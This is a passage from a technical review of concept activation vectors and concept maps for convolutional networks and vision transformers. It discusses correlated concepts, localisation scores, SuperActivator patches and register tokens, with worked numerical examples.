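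Rane and colleagues assess all the concepts jointly instead. Their simulation included concepts that did not influence the network but were correlated with concepts that did. As this correlation rose from 0 to 0.6, the importance that linear probes assigned to the irrelevant concepts grew 8- to 12-fold, while the joint method's estimate grew by at most a fifth. They also tested whether a skin-lesion classifier used a timestamp that never appeared in its training images. The joint method gave the timestamp less than 1% of the total importance, while a standard CAV gave it between 0.5% and 11%, depending on the test images.

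The joint method needs labels for every concept it considers, so it can't identify an accompanying concept that isn't on the list. It does measure how much of the variation the listed concepts leave unexplained, which can help the analyst notice that something is missing. But it measures how important concepts are in a layer, so it doesn't replace a CAV for ranking pictures.

### When the companion is the discovery

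A correlation may be what someone looking for bias wants to find. If a network learned from photographs in which nearly all the nurses were women, a vector for "nurse" that includes "woman" may reveal that the network associates the two. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues suggest that difference-of-means CAVs could be especially useful for removing bias, because they capture every feature correlated with the concept.

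That argument works only if the correlation comes from the network. A vector can also pick up a correlation from the analyst's pictures. In the timestamp test, for example, the network could not have learned to use the timestamp, and the correlation existed only in the test images. An analyst can check the source of a correlation by learning the vector again from pictures that lack it. If the "nurse" vector still includes "woman" when both sets of pictures contain equal numbers of men and women, the network probably links the two concepts.

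This also explains why the advice to use hard negatives seems to conflict with Ramaswamy and colleagues' recommendation to use example pictures that resemble the training data. Such pictures preserve the correlations the network learned from, so they suit a description of the network on its usual images. Hard negatives deliberately break those correlations, which suits a search for the concept itself.

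Correcting a bias also requires a vector that represents only that bias. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) describes ClArC, a family of methods that use a CAV to represent a misleading feature, or confounder. One version removes the component of the network's activations that lies along the vector, and another retrains the network with a penalty for sensitivity to the vector's direction.

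Suppose the confounder is a ruler in pictures of skin lesions, and its vector is (1, 0.5) because rulers often appear next to suspicious lesions. The second channel carries evidence of disease. A picture of a lesion without a ruler has the activation (0, 1). Removing the vector's component changes this to (−0.4, 0.8), so the correction erases a fifth of the evidence of disease even though there was no ruler to correct for.

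## How accurately do concept maps locate concepts?

Concept maps often locate everyday objects poorly. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues compared maps with outlines people had drawn around the objects, and found that on average only 16% of the positive values in an ordinary CAV's map fell on the object. The best type of vector they tried reached 23%. These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how large the objects are, but other tests have also found maps that highlight the wrong places.

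Most methods start with a weighted sum of channels at each position. They differ in how they learn the weights and scale the result.

### Labelling every position

Wang and Lee (2022), in *Exploring Concept Contribution Spatially*, wanted to keep the background out of the score when an object fills only a small part of the picture. Their Spatial Activation Concept Vector (SACV) comes from single positions. They take pictures that show the concept all over, such as close-ups of striped cloth, and split each activation map into its positions. A linear classifier then learns to separate these positions from the positions of pictures showing other concepts. Its weight vector, v, has one weight per channel and gives two maps:

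concept map: S(i) = a(i) · v

contribution map: C(i) = g(i) · v

Here a(i) is the activation at position i, and g(i) is the gradient of the class output with respect to a(i). The first map shows where the activation matches the concept, and the second shows where moving the activation along v would raise the class output.

With 50 pictures and a 14 × 14 grid, the classifier has 9,800 examples of the concept instead of 50. They aren't independent, since neighbouring positions in a picture tend to be alike, but having more of them makes the classifier less likely to separate concept examples from the others by chance.

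The position labels are correct only if the concept fills the frame. Suppose each concept picture has a car in one of its four positions and road in the other three. Every position gets the label "car", so three out of four labels are wrong. With the difference of means, labelling positions gives the same vector as the ordinary pooled CAV, because the average over all positions of all pictures equals the average of the pooled activations. If the negative pictures show neither cars nor roads, this CAV has a weight of 1/4 for cars and 3/4 for roads.

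Wang and Lee tested the concept "striped" on VGG19, an ImageNet classifier. The highest value in the map was between 5.64 and 9.10 for four photographs of zebras, and between 2.07 and 3.94 for a boat, hay, an elephant and a butterfly. In later layers the bright areas were on the zebras, but an early layer didn't pick out the stripes. There are only a few examples and no outlines to compare the maps with, so these results don't give an error rate.

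Wang and Lee also argue that scoring each position separately removes interference from the background. This stops background positions from adding to the score, but it can't remove the background's effect on the activation at the zebra. In the closely related VGG-16, each position in the last map can depend on an area 212 pixels wide.

### Scaling a map against the example pictures

Visual-TCAV, the method of De Santis and colleagues, applies a pooled difference-of-means CAV and sets negative values to zero. It then rescales each value M(i):

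scaled M(i) = (min(max(M(i), ℓ), u) − ℓ) / (u − ℓ)

The limits ℓ and u are typical high values in the maps of the negative pictures and the concept pictures, respectively. If ℓ is 1 and u is 5, the values 0.5, 3 and 7 become 0, 0.5 and 1. A scaled value of 0 therefore means the match is no better than in a typical negative picture.

The alternative is to scale each map by its own lowest and highest values. This always makes some part of the picture bright, since even a map with values of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 becomes 0, 0.5 and 1.

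De Santis and colleagues compared the two in an experiment where they knew exactly where the concept was. They trained small networks on pictures of cucumbers, taxis and zebras, adding a tag to some of them: a letter in a coloured square, with a random size and position. Cucumbers had a "C", taxis a "T" and zebras a "Z". For the network whose training pictures all had tags, they made concept maps of each tag in the last three layers, which had grids of 28 × 28, 14 × 14 and 7 × 7. They measured the overlap with

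soft IoU = Σ M(i) t(i) / (Σ M(i) + Σ t(i) − Σ M(i) t(i))

where M(i) is now the scaled value, and t(i) is 1 on the tag and 0 elsewhere. A perfect map scores 1. For each tag, they used 200 pictures with the tag and 200 without it.

| Tag | Scaling | Overlap with the tag | Average map value without the tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | Example pictures | 0.425 | 0.003 |
| C | Each map separately | 0.400 | 0.441 |
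| T | Example pictures | 0.446 | 0.001 |
| T | Each map separately | 0.414 | 0.267 |
| Z | Example pictures | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The two ways of scaling gave similar overlaps, but scaling each map separately caused far more false alarms. Graziani and colleagues turn maps into masks by keeping the values above the 80th percentile. This carries a similar risk if the percentile comes from the map itself, because the mask then always covers a fifth of the picture, whether or not the concept is there.

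Soft IoU can't be higher than the share of the map's total that lies on the tag, so on average at least 43% to 45% of the scaled map was on the "C" or "T". But the tags are unusually easy to locate because they have a distinctive colour, nothing else in the picture reliably appears next to them, and the network depended on them.

The blank map for "Z" is a different kind of failure. This network had learned to classify any picture without a "C" or a "T" as a zebra, which it could do without detecting the "Z". A blank map can mean that the layer doesn't represent the concept, even when the concept is visible in the picture.

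### Learning from cut-out regions

*ConEx* learns its vectors from image regions instead of whole images. GPT-4o suggests attributes for each class, and the segmentation model GroundedSAM locates them in photographs. *ConEx* keeps an attribute only if GroundedSAM finds it in at least 15% of the class's photographs and the outlined areas overlap the object sufficiently. This left 3,602 concepts for ImageNet.

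Each vector comes from 100 regions that show the concept and 100 that show other concepts. Painting everything outside a region black would create an artificial edge that the network would respond to. *ConEx* avoids this by applying the mask at every layer, so that only activations from inside the region remain. At the first layer, it also fills a narrow border with the average of the neighbouring pixels inside the region.

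To scale the map, it divides by the highest value u that the pooled vector w produces on the average activation of the concept regions, μ_c, and caps the result at 1:

scaled M(i) = min(1, M(i) / u), where u = max over j of w · μ_c(j)

Unlike Visual-TCAV's formula, this one has no lower limit, so a weak match that is common in random photographs stays faintly visible.

The first of three relevant tests compared concept vectors learned from image regions with vectors learned from full images. The average cosine similarity with new regions of the same concept was 0.68 for the region vectors and 0.59 for the full-image vectors. This favours learning from regions, but the test images were also cut-out regions, so they resembled only the region vectors' training images. The test also didn't measure how accurately either method locates concepts.

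The second test used outlines of whole objects. For this, *ConEx* multiplies each concept map by a second map, which shows how much each position contributes to the class output, and combines all the concepts of a class. On ResNet-50, the mean IoU with the outlines was 0.76, compared with 0.75 for the next-best method, which doesn't use concepts. That is much higher than any score for single concepts, but this test is easier, because a map for "yellow beak" that marked a hornbill's wing would still be inside the hornbill's outline.

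The third test comes closer to testing single concepts. Its concepts are the five removable parts of the computer-generated birds in the FunnyBirds dataset. If a part is bright in the combined map, removing it should lower the class output. The score is (1 + ρ) / 2, where ρ is the rank correlation between a part's total in the map and the fall in output. *ConEx* scored 0.64 and the best other method 0.61, which correspond to correlations of only 0.28 and 0.22. The test could still fail to detect that a map for "beak" is in the wrong place.

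### How much of the map is on the object?

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues did test single concepts, using a late layer of ResNet-50 and 148 kinds of outlined object. Their segmentation score is the share of the map's positive values inside the outline:

score = Σ t(i) max(0, m(i)) / Σ max(0, m(i))

They averaged this over photographs and concepts.

| Vector | Flattened | Pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 0.161 | 0.186 |
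| Difference of means | 0.143 | 0.155 |
| Trained on outlined areas | 0.231 | 0.225 |
| Average of the classifier and outline-trained vectors | 0.193 | 0.205 |

Pooling raised the score for every vector except the outline-trained one, where the difference was about the same size as the variation between repeats. Pooling gives a classifier far fewer ways to fit incidental patterns, such as the sky in one corner of "building" photographs.

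Visual-TCAV uses pooled difference-of-means vectors, which scored lowest of the four pooled vectors in the table. Visual-TCAV also applies a lower limit, which might have improved the score by removing weak values from the background, but this comparison didn't include that limit.

The outline-trained vectors were the best at marking objects but not at detecting them. The flattened version's detection accuracy was 63.3%, against 82.9% for the ordinary classifier. One reason is that the two kinds of training favour different features. Suppose a car covers ten positions, eight with shiny metal and two with wheels. Marking the metal gets eight positions right and marking the wheels gets two, so training on outlines favours the metal. But fridges and kettles are shiny too, so wheels are better evidence that a photograph contains a car.

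This matches what the maps showed. The ordinary classifiers' maps were often brightest on the wheels and the road beneath them, while the outline-trained vectors' maps spread more evenly over the car, often following its texture. Because the segmentation score comes only from pictures that contain the object, a vector for "shiny metal" could score highly on cars without representing cars. An analyst should therefore also look at maps for pictures of other shiny metal objects, such as fridges.

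Other evidence also suggests that outline training can find something too general. The flattened outline-trained vectors for different objects had an average cosine of 0.34 with each other, compared with 0.09 for classifiers. Pooling reduced the outline-trained average to 0.06, so the problem seems to be mainly with the flattened version.

Averaging the pooled classifier and the pooled outline-trained vector kept the classifier's accuracy at 84.8% and raised its segmentation score from 0.186 to 0.205. Training one vector for both classification and segmentation should be more flexible, but its segmentation score was only 0.152. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found this version difficult to optimise reliably.

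### Small objects and other problems with the score

A map with the same positive value everywhere would score exactly the share of the frame that the object covers. A score of 0.16 can therefore be good or bad:

| Share of the frame covered by the object | Score of a uniform map | A score of 0.16 is |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 16 times as high |
| 4% | 0.04 | 4 times as high |
| 16% | 0.16 | the same |
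| 40% | 0.40 | less than half as high |

The test included objects that covered as little as 1% of the image. One position on a 7 × 7 grid covers about 2%, so even a perfect map of such an object would have to highlight an area about twice its size. Reducing the object's outline to the grid's resolution doesn't solve this, because rounding might make the object fill a whole position or disappear.

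The comparisons between vectors are more reliable than the scores themselves, because every vector was tested on the same kinds of photograph. Dividing each score by the object's share of the frame and reporting small and large objects separately would both help. For example, *CE-FAM* used a similar measure, the share of a map's total that falls inside the labelled area, and its maps on ResNet-50 averaged 0.233 for objects but only 0.067 for parts of objects. Parts are smaller than the objects they belong to, so some of this gap would exist even if the maps were equally good.

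Spreading the offset over the map also affects the segmentation score. In the earlier example of a zebra in grass, it hid the grass, which would raise the score from 0.4 to 1 even though the vector still included grass.

The score also doesn't penalise a map for missing most of an object. A map that marks only one hoof of a horse gets a perfect score. Soft IoU does penalise this, so it makes sense to report both.

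### White throats on black-throated birds

A wrong map matters more when people use it to explain a decision. Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett (2025), in *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, tested explanations from a post-hoc concept bottleneck model, which replaces the final step of an existing network. The new step scores each concept with a CAV, then predicts the class from those scores alone.

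The experiment used 112 concepts, such as "white throat", and a ResNet-18 trained to recognise 200 species of bird. Each CAV was learned by an SVM from pooled activations, with 100 pictures in each set. Classifying the birds through the concepts reduced the network's accuracy from 75.4% to 59.1%.

Aysel and colleagues calculated a concept's importance to a prediction by multiplying its score by its weight for the predicted class. They then used the data set's labels to check whether the most important concepts were in the picture. The most important concept was present 49.3% of the time, or 55.4% when the prediction was correct. Across all test pictures, 41.2% of the top five concepts were present. For one picture of an American redstart, the top concept was "white throat", although the bird's throat was black.

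Part of this poor result may come from concepts whose absence counts as evidence. A concept with a negative score and a negative weight contributes positively to the prediction. If "white throat" has a score of −1 and a weight of −2 for redstarts, it adds +2 because the throat isn't white, and the existence test would count that as an error. When Aysel and colleagues ranked concepts by score alone, the top concept was present 84.3% of the time, so the CAVs were much better at detecting concepts than the first figures suggest. An explanation that lists "white throat" without indicating that its absence was the evidence would still mislead the reader.

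Another metric is the cosine between each concept's weights over all 200 species and the annotators' description of those species. Many values were far below 1, and the value for "black eye" was −0.63. This evidence is weaker because adding the same amount to a concept's weight for every species would change the cosine but not which species has the highest output.

To test location, the researchers applied each CAV to the last activation map and marked the area of the picture where the result was brightest. The data set gives the centres of 12 body parts, and 89 of the concepts could be matched to one of these parts. They then checked whether the marked area contained the centre of the matching part. The table shows the results for the most important concept, with the figure expected if the marked area were placed at random.

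| Share of the picture marked | Contained the centre | Random placement |
|---|---|---|
| One twelfth | 13.3% | 8.3% |
| A quarter | 33.4% | 25% |
| Half | 59.0% | 50% |

The maps were only slightly better than random placement. Random placement is a weak baseline because birds aren't randomly placed in pictures, and a map that always marked the middle of the picture might well do better. The figures were similar (14.9%, 39.2% and 54.5%) for the concepts with the highest scores, most of which were present, so absent concepts don't seem to be the main problem.

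Some maps covered far too much. The map for "grey leg" on a nuthatch covered the bird's whole body. Others highlighted the wrong part, such as a map for "blue crown" that marked the area around the leg. Correlated features are a likely cause, because a bird's parts always appear together. If most of the grey-legged birds in the training pictures also have pale bellies, an SVM can detect "grey leg" from the belly.

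Aysel and colleagues acknowledge that their body-part locations are a best guess, and that it is debatable whether such heat maps capture a concept's location. The test also gives a leg only one centre, so a map that correctly marked the foot could fail. But the labels alone are unlikely to explain results this close to chance.

### Why is the road bright?

A map for "car" could highlight the road for at least three reasons. The activation at the road may include information about the car, because the grid is coarse and the receptive fields are wide. The vector may encode roads along with cars. Or the network itself may use roads to recognise cars.

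Suppose a layer has one channel for cars and one for roads, and the picture has three positions: a car, the road next to it, and a distant stretch of road. The car also slightly affects the activations at the second position.

| | Car | Nearby road | Distant road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation (car, road) | (2, 0) | (0.5, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Map with the vector (1, 0) | 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Map with the vector (1, 0.7) | 2 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
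| Vector (1, 0), car painted over | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Vector (1, 0.7), car painted over | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The road near the car is bright in the concept map with either vector. Painting over the car in the image reveals the cause, because the road then goes dark if the car's influence had spread into it and stays bright if the vector includes roads.

The third cause is that neither vector's map uses the class output. A road can therefore be bright in the map even if the network ignores roads when it recognises cars. To test whether the network uses the road, the analyst has to change the road and see whether the output changes.

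| Test | Wide receptive fields | Vector includes roads | Network uses roads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paint over the car. Does the road stay bright? | No | Yes | Could be either |
| Relearn the vector with many empty roads as negatives. Does the road stay bright? | Yes, near the car | No | Could be either |
| Paint over the road. Does the output for the car's class fall? | Not for this reason | Not for this reason | Yes |

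More than one cause can apply at once. In the segmentation test, all the vectors used activations from the same layer of the same network, so the improvement from 0.161 to 0.231 must come from the vectors and their offsets. The original vectors and offsets therefore caused at least part of the error. The rest could come from any of the three causes, or from concepts that don't have a single direction in that layer.

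Another way to check whether the coarse grid is the problem is to make the map in an earlier layer. De Santis and colleagues got finer maps of church pews this way, but "car" was hard to recognise in the earlier layers, so a worse map there doesn't rule out a problem with the grid.

In their experiments with tagged pictures, one network relied on the tags rather than the objects. When they tested it on pictures with the wrong tags, such as cucumbers with a "T", it classified most of these cucumbers as taxis. Its maps were good for the "T" and "C" tags but poor for the cucumbers. A better cucumber vector might not have helped much, because the network didn't need to learn much about what cucumbers look like.

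Painting over part of a photograph can also change the output simply because the result looks odd, so it's worth repeating the test with different fillings, such as blur and noise. De Santis and colleagues avoid painting by editing the activations directly. At each position, they measure how far the activation extends along the pooled vector w:

α(i) = a(i) · w / ‖w‖²

They then subtract max(0, α(i) − β) w, where β is the average of α over the negative pictures. This removes only the part of the match that exceeds that average. In a version of ResNet-50, removing the concepts they had rated most important lowered the class output much more than removing those rated third.

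They made this change at every position. Making it separately inside and outside the car's outline would show how much the class output depends on the bright road positions. If the output falls only when the change is inside the outline, the network probably isn't using what made the road bright. If it also falls when the change is outside, painting over the car would help show whether the bright road positions carried information about the road or about the car next to it.

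## Does the match hold in vision transformers?

The match holds only partly in vision transformers. The few patches that match a concept vector most strongly are good evidence that the concept is in the picture, but many other patches that show the concept score no higher than background patches. The most detailed evidence comes from *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, a December 2025 study.

### How attention mixes the patches

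A vision transformer cuts a picture into square patches and turns each one into a list of numbers. A picture of 224 × 224 pixels, cut into patches of 16 × 16 pixels, gives a 14 × 14 grid, or 196 patches. The network also adds numbers that encode each patch's position. To represent the whole picture, some transformers average the patches' lists at the end (*Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, 2026), and others use an extra list, called the class token, that belongs to no patch.

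In each layer, self-attention adds to every patch a weighted average of information from all the patches. The weights depend on what the patches contain, so a patch of grass can take in information about a zebra on the other side of the picture, even in the first layer. In a convolutional network, distant pixels tend to have little influence. If a vision transformer classifies from the class token, training doesn't directly require a patch's final activation to describe that patch.

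*ConEx* leaves concept maps for transformers as an open problem, partly because a small feature such as a bird's beak may be split between patches that attention then mixes. *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (2026) tested such maps on ViT-B/16, a standard vision transformer, for four ImageNet classes. The maps resembled general saliency maps more than maps of particular parts, although concepts defined by colour or texture, such as "yellow peel", were easier to locate.

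### How far the scores overlap

*The SuperActivator Mechanism* measured the problem in CLIP ViT-L/14, a model trained to match images with text, and Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct, a language model that accepts images. The main photographs came from COCO (5,000 everyday scenes), Pascal (4,503) and OpenSurfaces (3,578, with labels for materials such as wood and leather). The researchers centred the activations and learned concept vectors from individual patches. A patch's score is the dot product of its activation and the concept vector, s(i) = a(i) · v.

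They compared patches inside a concept's labelled area with patches from images that don't contain the concept. They left out patches outside the labelled area in images that do contain it, because attention might have carried information about the concept into them. This makes the comparison easier than producing a real concept map, which should stay dark in those patches.

On OpenSurfaces, the share of inside patches that scored above the 98th percentile of outside patches grew with depth and levelled off in the middle layers, peaking at only about 40%. Suppose 10 of a picture's 196 patches show the concept, and a map marks every patch above that cut-off. At the peak rate, it would mark 4 of the 10, plus about 4 (2%) of the other 186. About half of the marked patches would be wrong, and the map would miss 6 of the 10 patches that show the concept.

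The cut-off is demanding, so the scores can still be useful despite the 40%. If both sets of scores formed bell curves of equal width, their averages would be 1.8 standard deviations apart, and an inside patch would outscore an outside one 90% of the time. But the inside scores have a long upper tail, so much of the separation comes from a small group of patches. In a photograph of a dog reflected in a car mirror, Llama's maps for "animal" and "person" highlighted the same area, although there was no person, but only the "animal" map contained extremely high scores.

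### Why a few patches stand out

The researchers call these extreme patches SuperActivators, and they trace them to attention itself. Suppose one part of a layer, an attention head, both chooses its weights by the concept and writes the concept back into the patches. The scores then change as follows:

new s(i) = s(i) + λ × Σ_j α(i, j) s(j), where α(i, j) is proportional to e^(γ s(i) s(j))

The weights α for each patch add up to 1, and γ and λ set the strength of the two effects. With γ = 0.1 and λ = 1, one step changes ten patches like this:

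| Patch | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest | 4 | 5.60 |
| Second | 2 | 3.01 |
| Each of the other eight | 0 | 0.60 |

The eight patches without the concept now score above zero, and this leakage spoils the map. The gap between the top two patches grows from 2 to 2.58, while the gap between the second patch and the rest grows only to 2.41. The researchers prove that gaps near the top grow faster whenever the scores, weighted by attention, have a long upper tail. If the step repeats often enough, attention concentrates on the most extreme patches and the relative differences among the high scores fade, but real networks seem to have too few layers to reach that point.

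Every concept had at least one such head in every model tested. For 80 of 83 combinations of concept and model, the gap between extreme and typical patches shrank more when the researchers switched off heads in order of how well they fitted this description than when they switched them off in random order. The theory doesn't explain why some patches score higher to begin with.

### Mean, maximum or class token?

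To rank whole pictures, an analyst has to turn the patch scores into one number. Here are three pictures ranked by a vector for "striped":

| Picture | Patch scores | Mean | Maximum | Mean of the top four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distant zebra | four at 10, the rest at 0 | 0.20 | 10 | 10 |
| Plain lawn | all at 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Sky with one stray patch | one at 11, the rest at 0 | 0.06 | 11 | 2.75 |

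The mean ranks the lawn first because four strong patches barely change an average over 196. The maximum scores the zebra far above the lawn, but a single stray patch can determine the score. Averaging the top few patches is a possible compromise, though it would penalise a concept that fills only one patch.

*The SuperActivator Mechanism* compared the first two options with the class token, for which the researchers learned separate vectors. They measured detection with the F1 score, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR / (P + R). For each concept and method, they chose the best layer and cut-off on separate validation pictures. These are the results for vectors from linear classifiers:

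| Photographs | Model | Mean | Class token | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | CLIP | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| COCO | Llama | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| Pascal | CLIP | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Pascal | Llama | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.82 |
| OpenSurfaces | CLIP | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| OpenSurfaces | Llama | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.57 |

The maximum also scored higher than asking Llama directly whether the concept was present, which scored 0.69 on COCO. Across the three sets of photographs and three sets of texts, the maximum had the highest average in 47 of 48 combinations of data, model and type of vector. The class token can do just as well when a picture contains only one object. On the single-object artificial pictures used from CLEVR, CLIP's class token and maximum both scored 0.99, and the mean scored 0.81.

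This comparison somewhat disadvantages the mean because its vectors came from single patches rather than averaged activations. For the texts, where the models have no class token, the researchers did learn vectors from averages. On student essays with Llama, these vectors scored 0.55, compared with 0.51 for the mean of the individual scores and 0.64 for the maximum. F1 also depends on a cut-off, which a ranking doesn't need, so the results only suggest that the maximum would rank pictures better too.

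An image's highest patch score can detect a concept well even if most of the concept's patches are unreliable. When the researchers varied the cut-off, detection was usually best when only the top 5% to 10% of patches inside the concept exceeded it. One reason is that a picture without the concept has 196 patches, any of which could produce a high score. If each unrelated patch had an independent 2% chance of exceeding the cut-off, 98% of such pictures would contain at least one that did. To reduce this to 5% of pictures, only about one unrelated patch in 3,800 could exceed it. Neighbouring patches are alike, so the actual limit is less strict, but the cut-off still has to be high.

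Tuning the threshold for each concept matters less. With Llama on COCO, a fixed rule that let through the top 10% of patches inside the labelled areas scored 0.80, compared with 0.83 with tuning. The fixed rule still requires images with these labels.

### Do the strongest patches help to locate a concept?

The researchers averaged the activations of the strongest patches in a picture and used the result as a target for that picture, because marking only those patches would leave out most of the object. They then applied nine attribution methods, which estimate how much each patch contributes to the match with a target. Some of these methods hide parts of the picture. The researchers compared the picture-specific target with the ordinary concept vector.

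The table gives F1 scores against the labelled areas, again for vectors from linear classifiers. The plain map shows each patch's match with the concept vector, and the last two columns show the best of the nine methods.

| Photographs | Model | Plain concept map | Attribution, concept vector | Attribution, strongest patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | CLIP | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| COCO | Llama | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
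| Pascal | CLIP | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Pascal | Llama | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| OpenSurfaces | CLIP | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| OpenSurfaces | Llama | 0.31 | 0.60 | 0.68 |

The new target usually helps the attribution methods a little. But on COCO the plain map beats all of them with either target, even though choosing the best of nine after the fact favours attribution. Using the strongest patches as the target for the plain map lowered its scores on COCO, from 0.65 to 0.50 for Llama. Attribution is clearly better for the materials in OpenSurfaces, so which map works better seems to depend on the concept and the model.

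The comparison of targets used only pictures that contain the concept and have at least one very strong patch, so it doesn't show how often the maps show high activation when the concept is absent.

### Background patches that describe the whole scene

Some patches hold very little information about their own place in the picture. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) studied DINOv2, a family of transformers that learn from unlabelled images. In the largest version, about 2% of patches had activations roughly ten times as long as the others. These patches were mostly in uniform background areas, where a patch adds little to what its neighbours already show.

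Simple classifiers trained on single patches revealed what these activations contain:

| Task | Ordinary patch | High-norm patch | Class token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the patch's position | 41.7% | 22.8% | not tested |
| Classify ImageNet photographs | 65.8% | 69.0% | 86.0% |
| Recognise the type of aircraft | 17.1% | 79.1% | 87.3% |

Darcet and colleagues concluded that the network reuses uninformative patches to store information about the whole scene. A patch of sky used this way can match "aeroplane" without showing one. The length of its activation vector adds to the problem, because a vector ten times as long needs a cosine of only 0.05 with the concept vector to get the same dot product as an ordinary patch with a cosine of 0.5. Taking the cosine at each patch removes the effect of length but not the stored information, which could make the map misleading even if the images are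 still ranked correctly.

To fix this, they retrained the network with a few extra lists, called registers, which it can use for storage and which they discard at the end. The high-norm patches disappeared. On one set of photographs, the score of a method that finds objects from patch activations rose from 35.3 to 55.4 with DINOv2 but fell from 38.8 to 37.1 with OpenCLIP.

*Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026) confirmed the main findings for the largest DINOv2 model but found that they don't apply to every model. High-norm patches also appeared in some small models, while the smallest DINOv2 model tested had clean maps. In PVT-b2, a transformer that shrinks its grid in stages, the high-norm patches predicted their position perfectly but were worse than ordinary patches at classifying the picture. It therefore makes sense to plot the length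 of each patch's activation before trusting a concept map from a particular model.

*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) removes these patches without retraining by editing the activations of the neurons that create them. *VGGT-Ω* (2026) uses registers to exchange information between the frames of an image sequence. It adds them to every frame and keeps them for later tasks.

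Registers may create a different problem for anyone who ranks pictures by the class token and then looks for the concept in the patches. *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features* (2025) notes that the class token can draw on registers as well as patches, so it may represent something that no longer corresponds to any place in the picture. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) found concepts in a DINO model that activate only on registers and describe properties of the whole scene. A patch map of such a concept would be blank even if the network represented the concept clearly.

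### Vectors that depend on position

Transformers don't need padding to tell left from right, because they receive each patch's position at the start. To test whether this makes CAVs depend on position, Nicolson and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained ViT-B/16 on the version of Elements that includes classes such as "striped triangles on the left". TCAV scores again differed between the left and right versions of a concept, though much less than in ResNet-50.

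They describe this evidence as preliminary. The extra training rewarded the network for using position, so the result doesn't show how strongly ordinary transformers tie concepts to positions. *Into the Rabbit Hull* gives some reason to expect such ties elsewhere, since the average maps of some DINO concepts were concentrated along one side of the picture.

Spatial norms can reveal uneven CAVs in convolutional networks, but not in transformers. Even if a vector has a separate weight for every patch, a large weight at the top left may not correspond to the top left of the picture, because attention may have brought in information from elsewhere. Comparing the total scores of a picture and its mirror image can still reveal unevenness.
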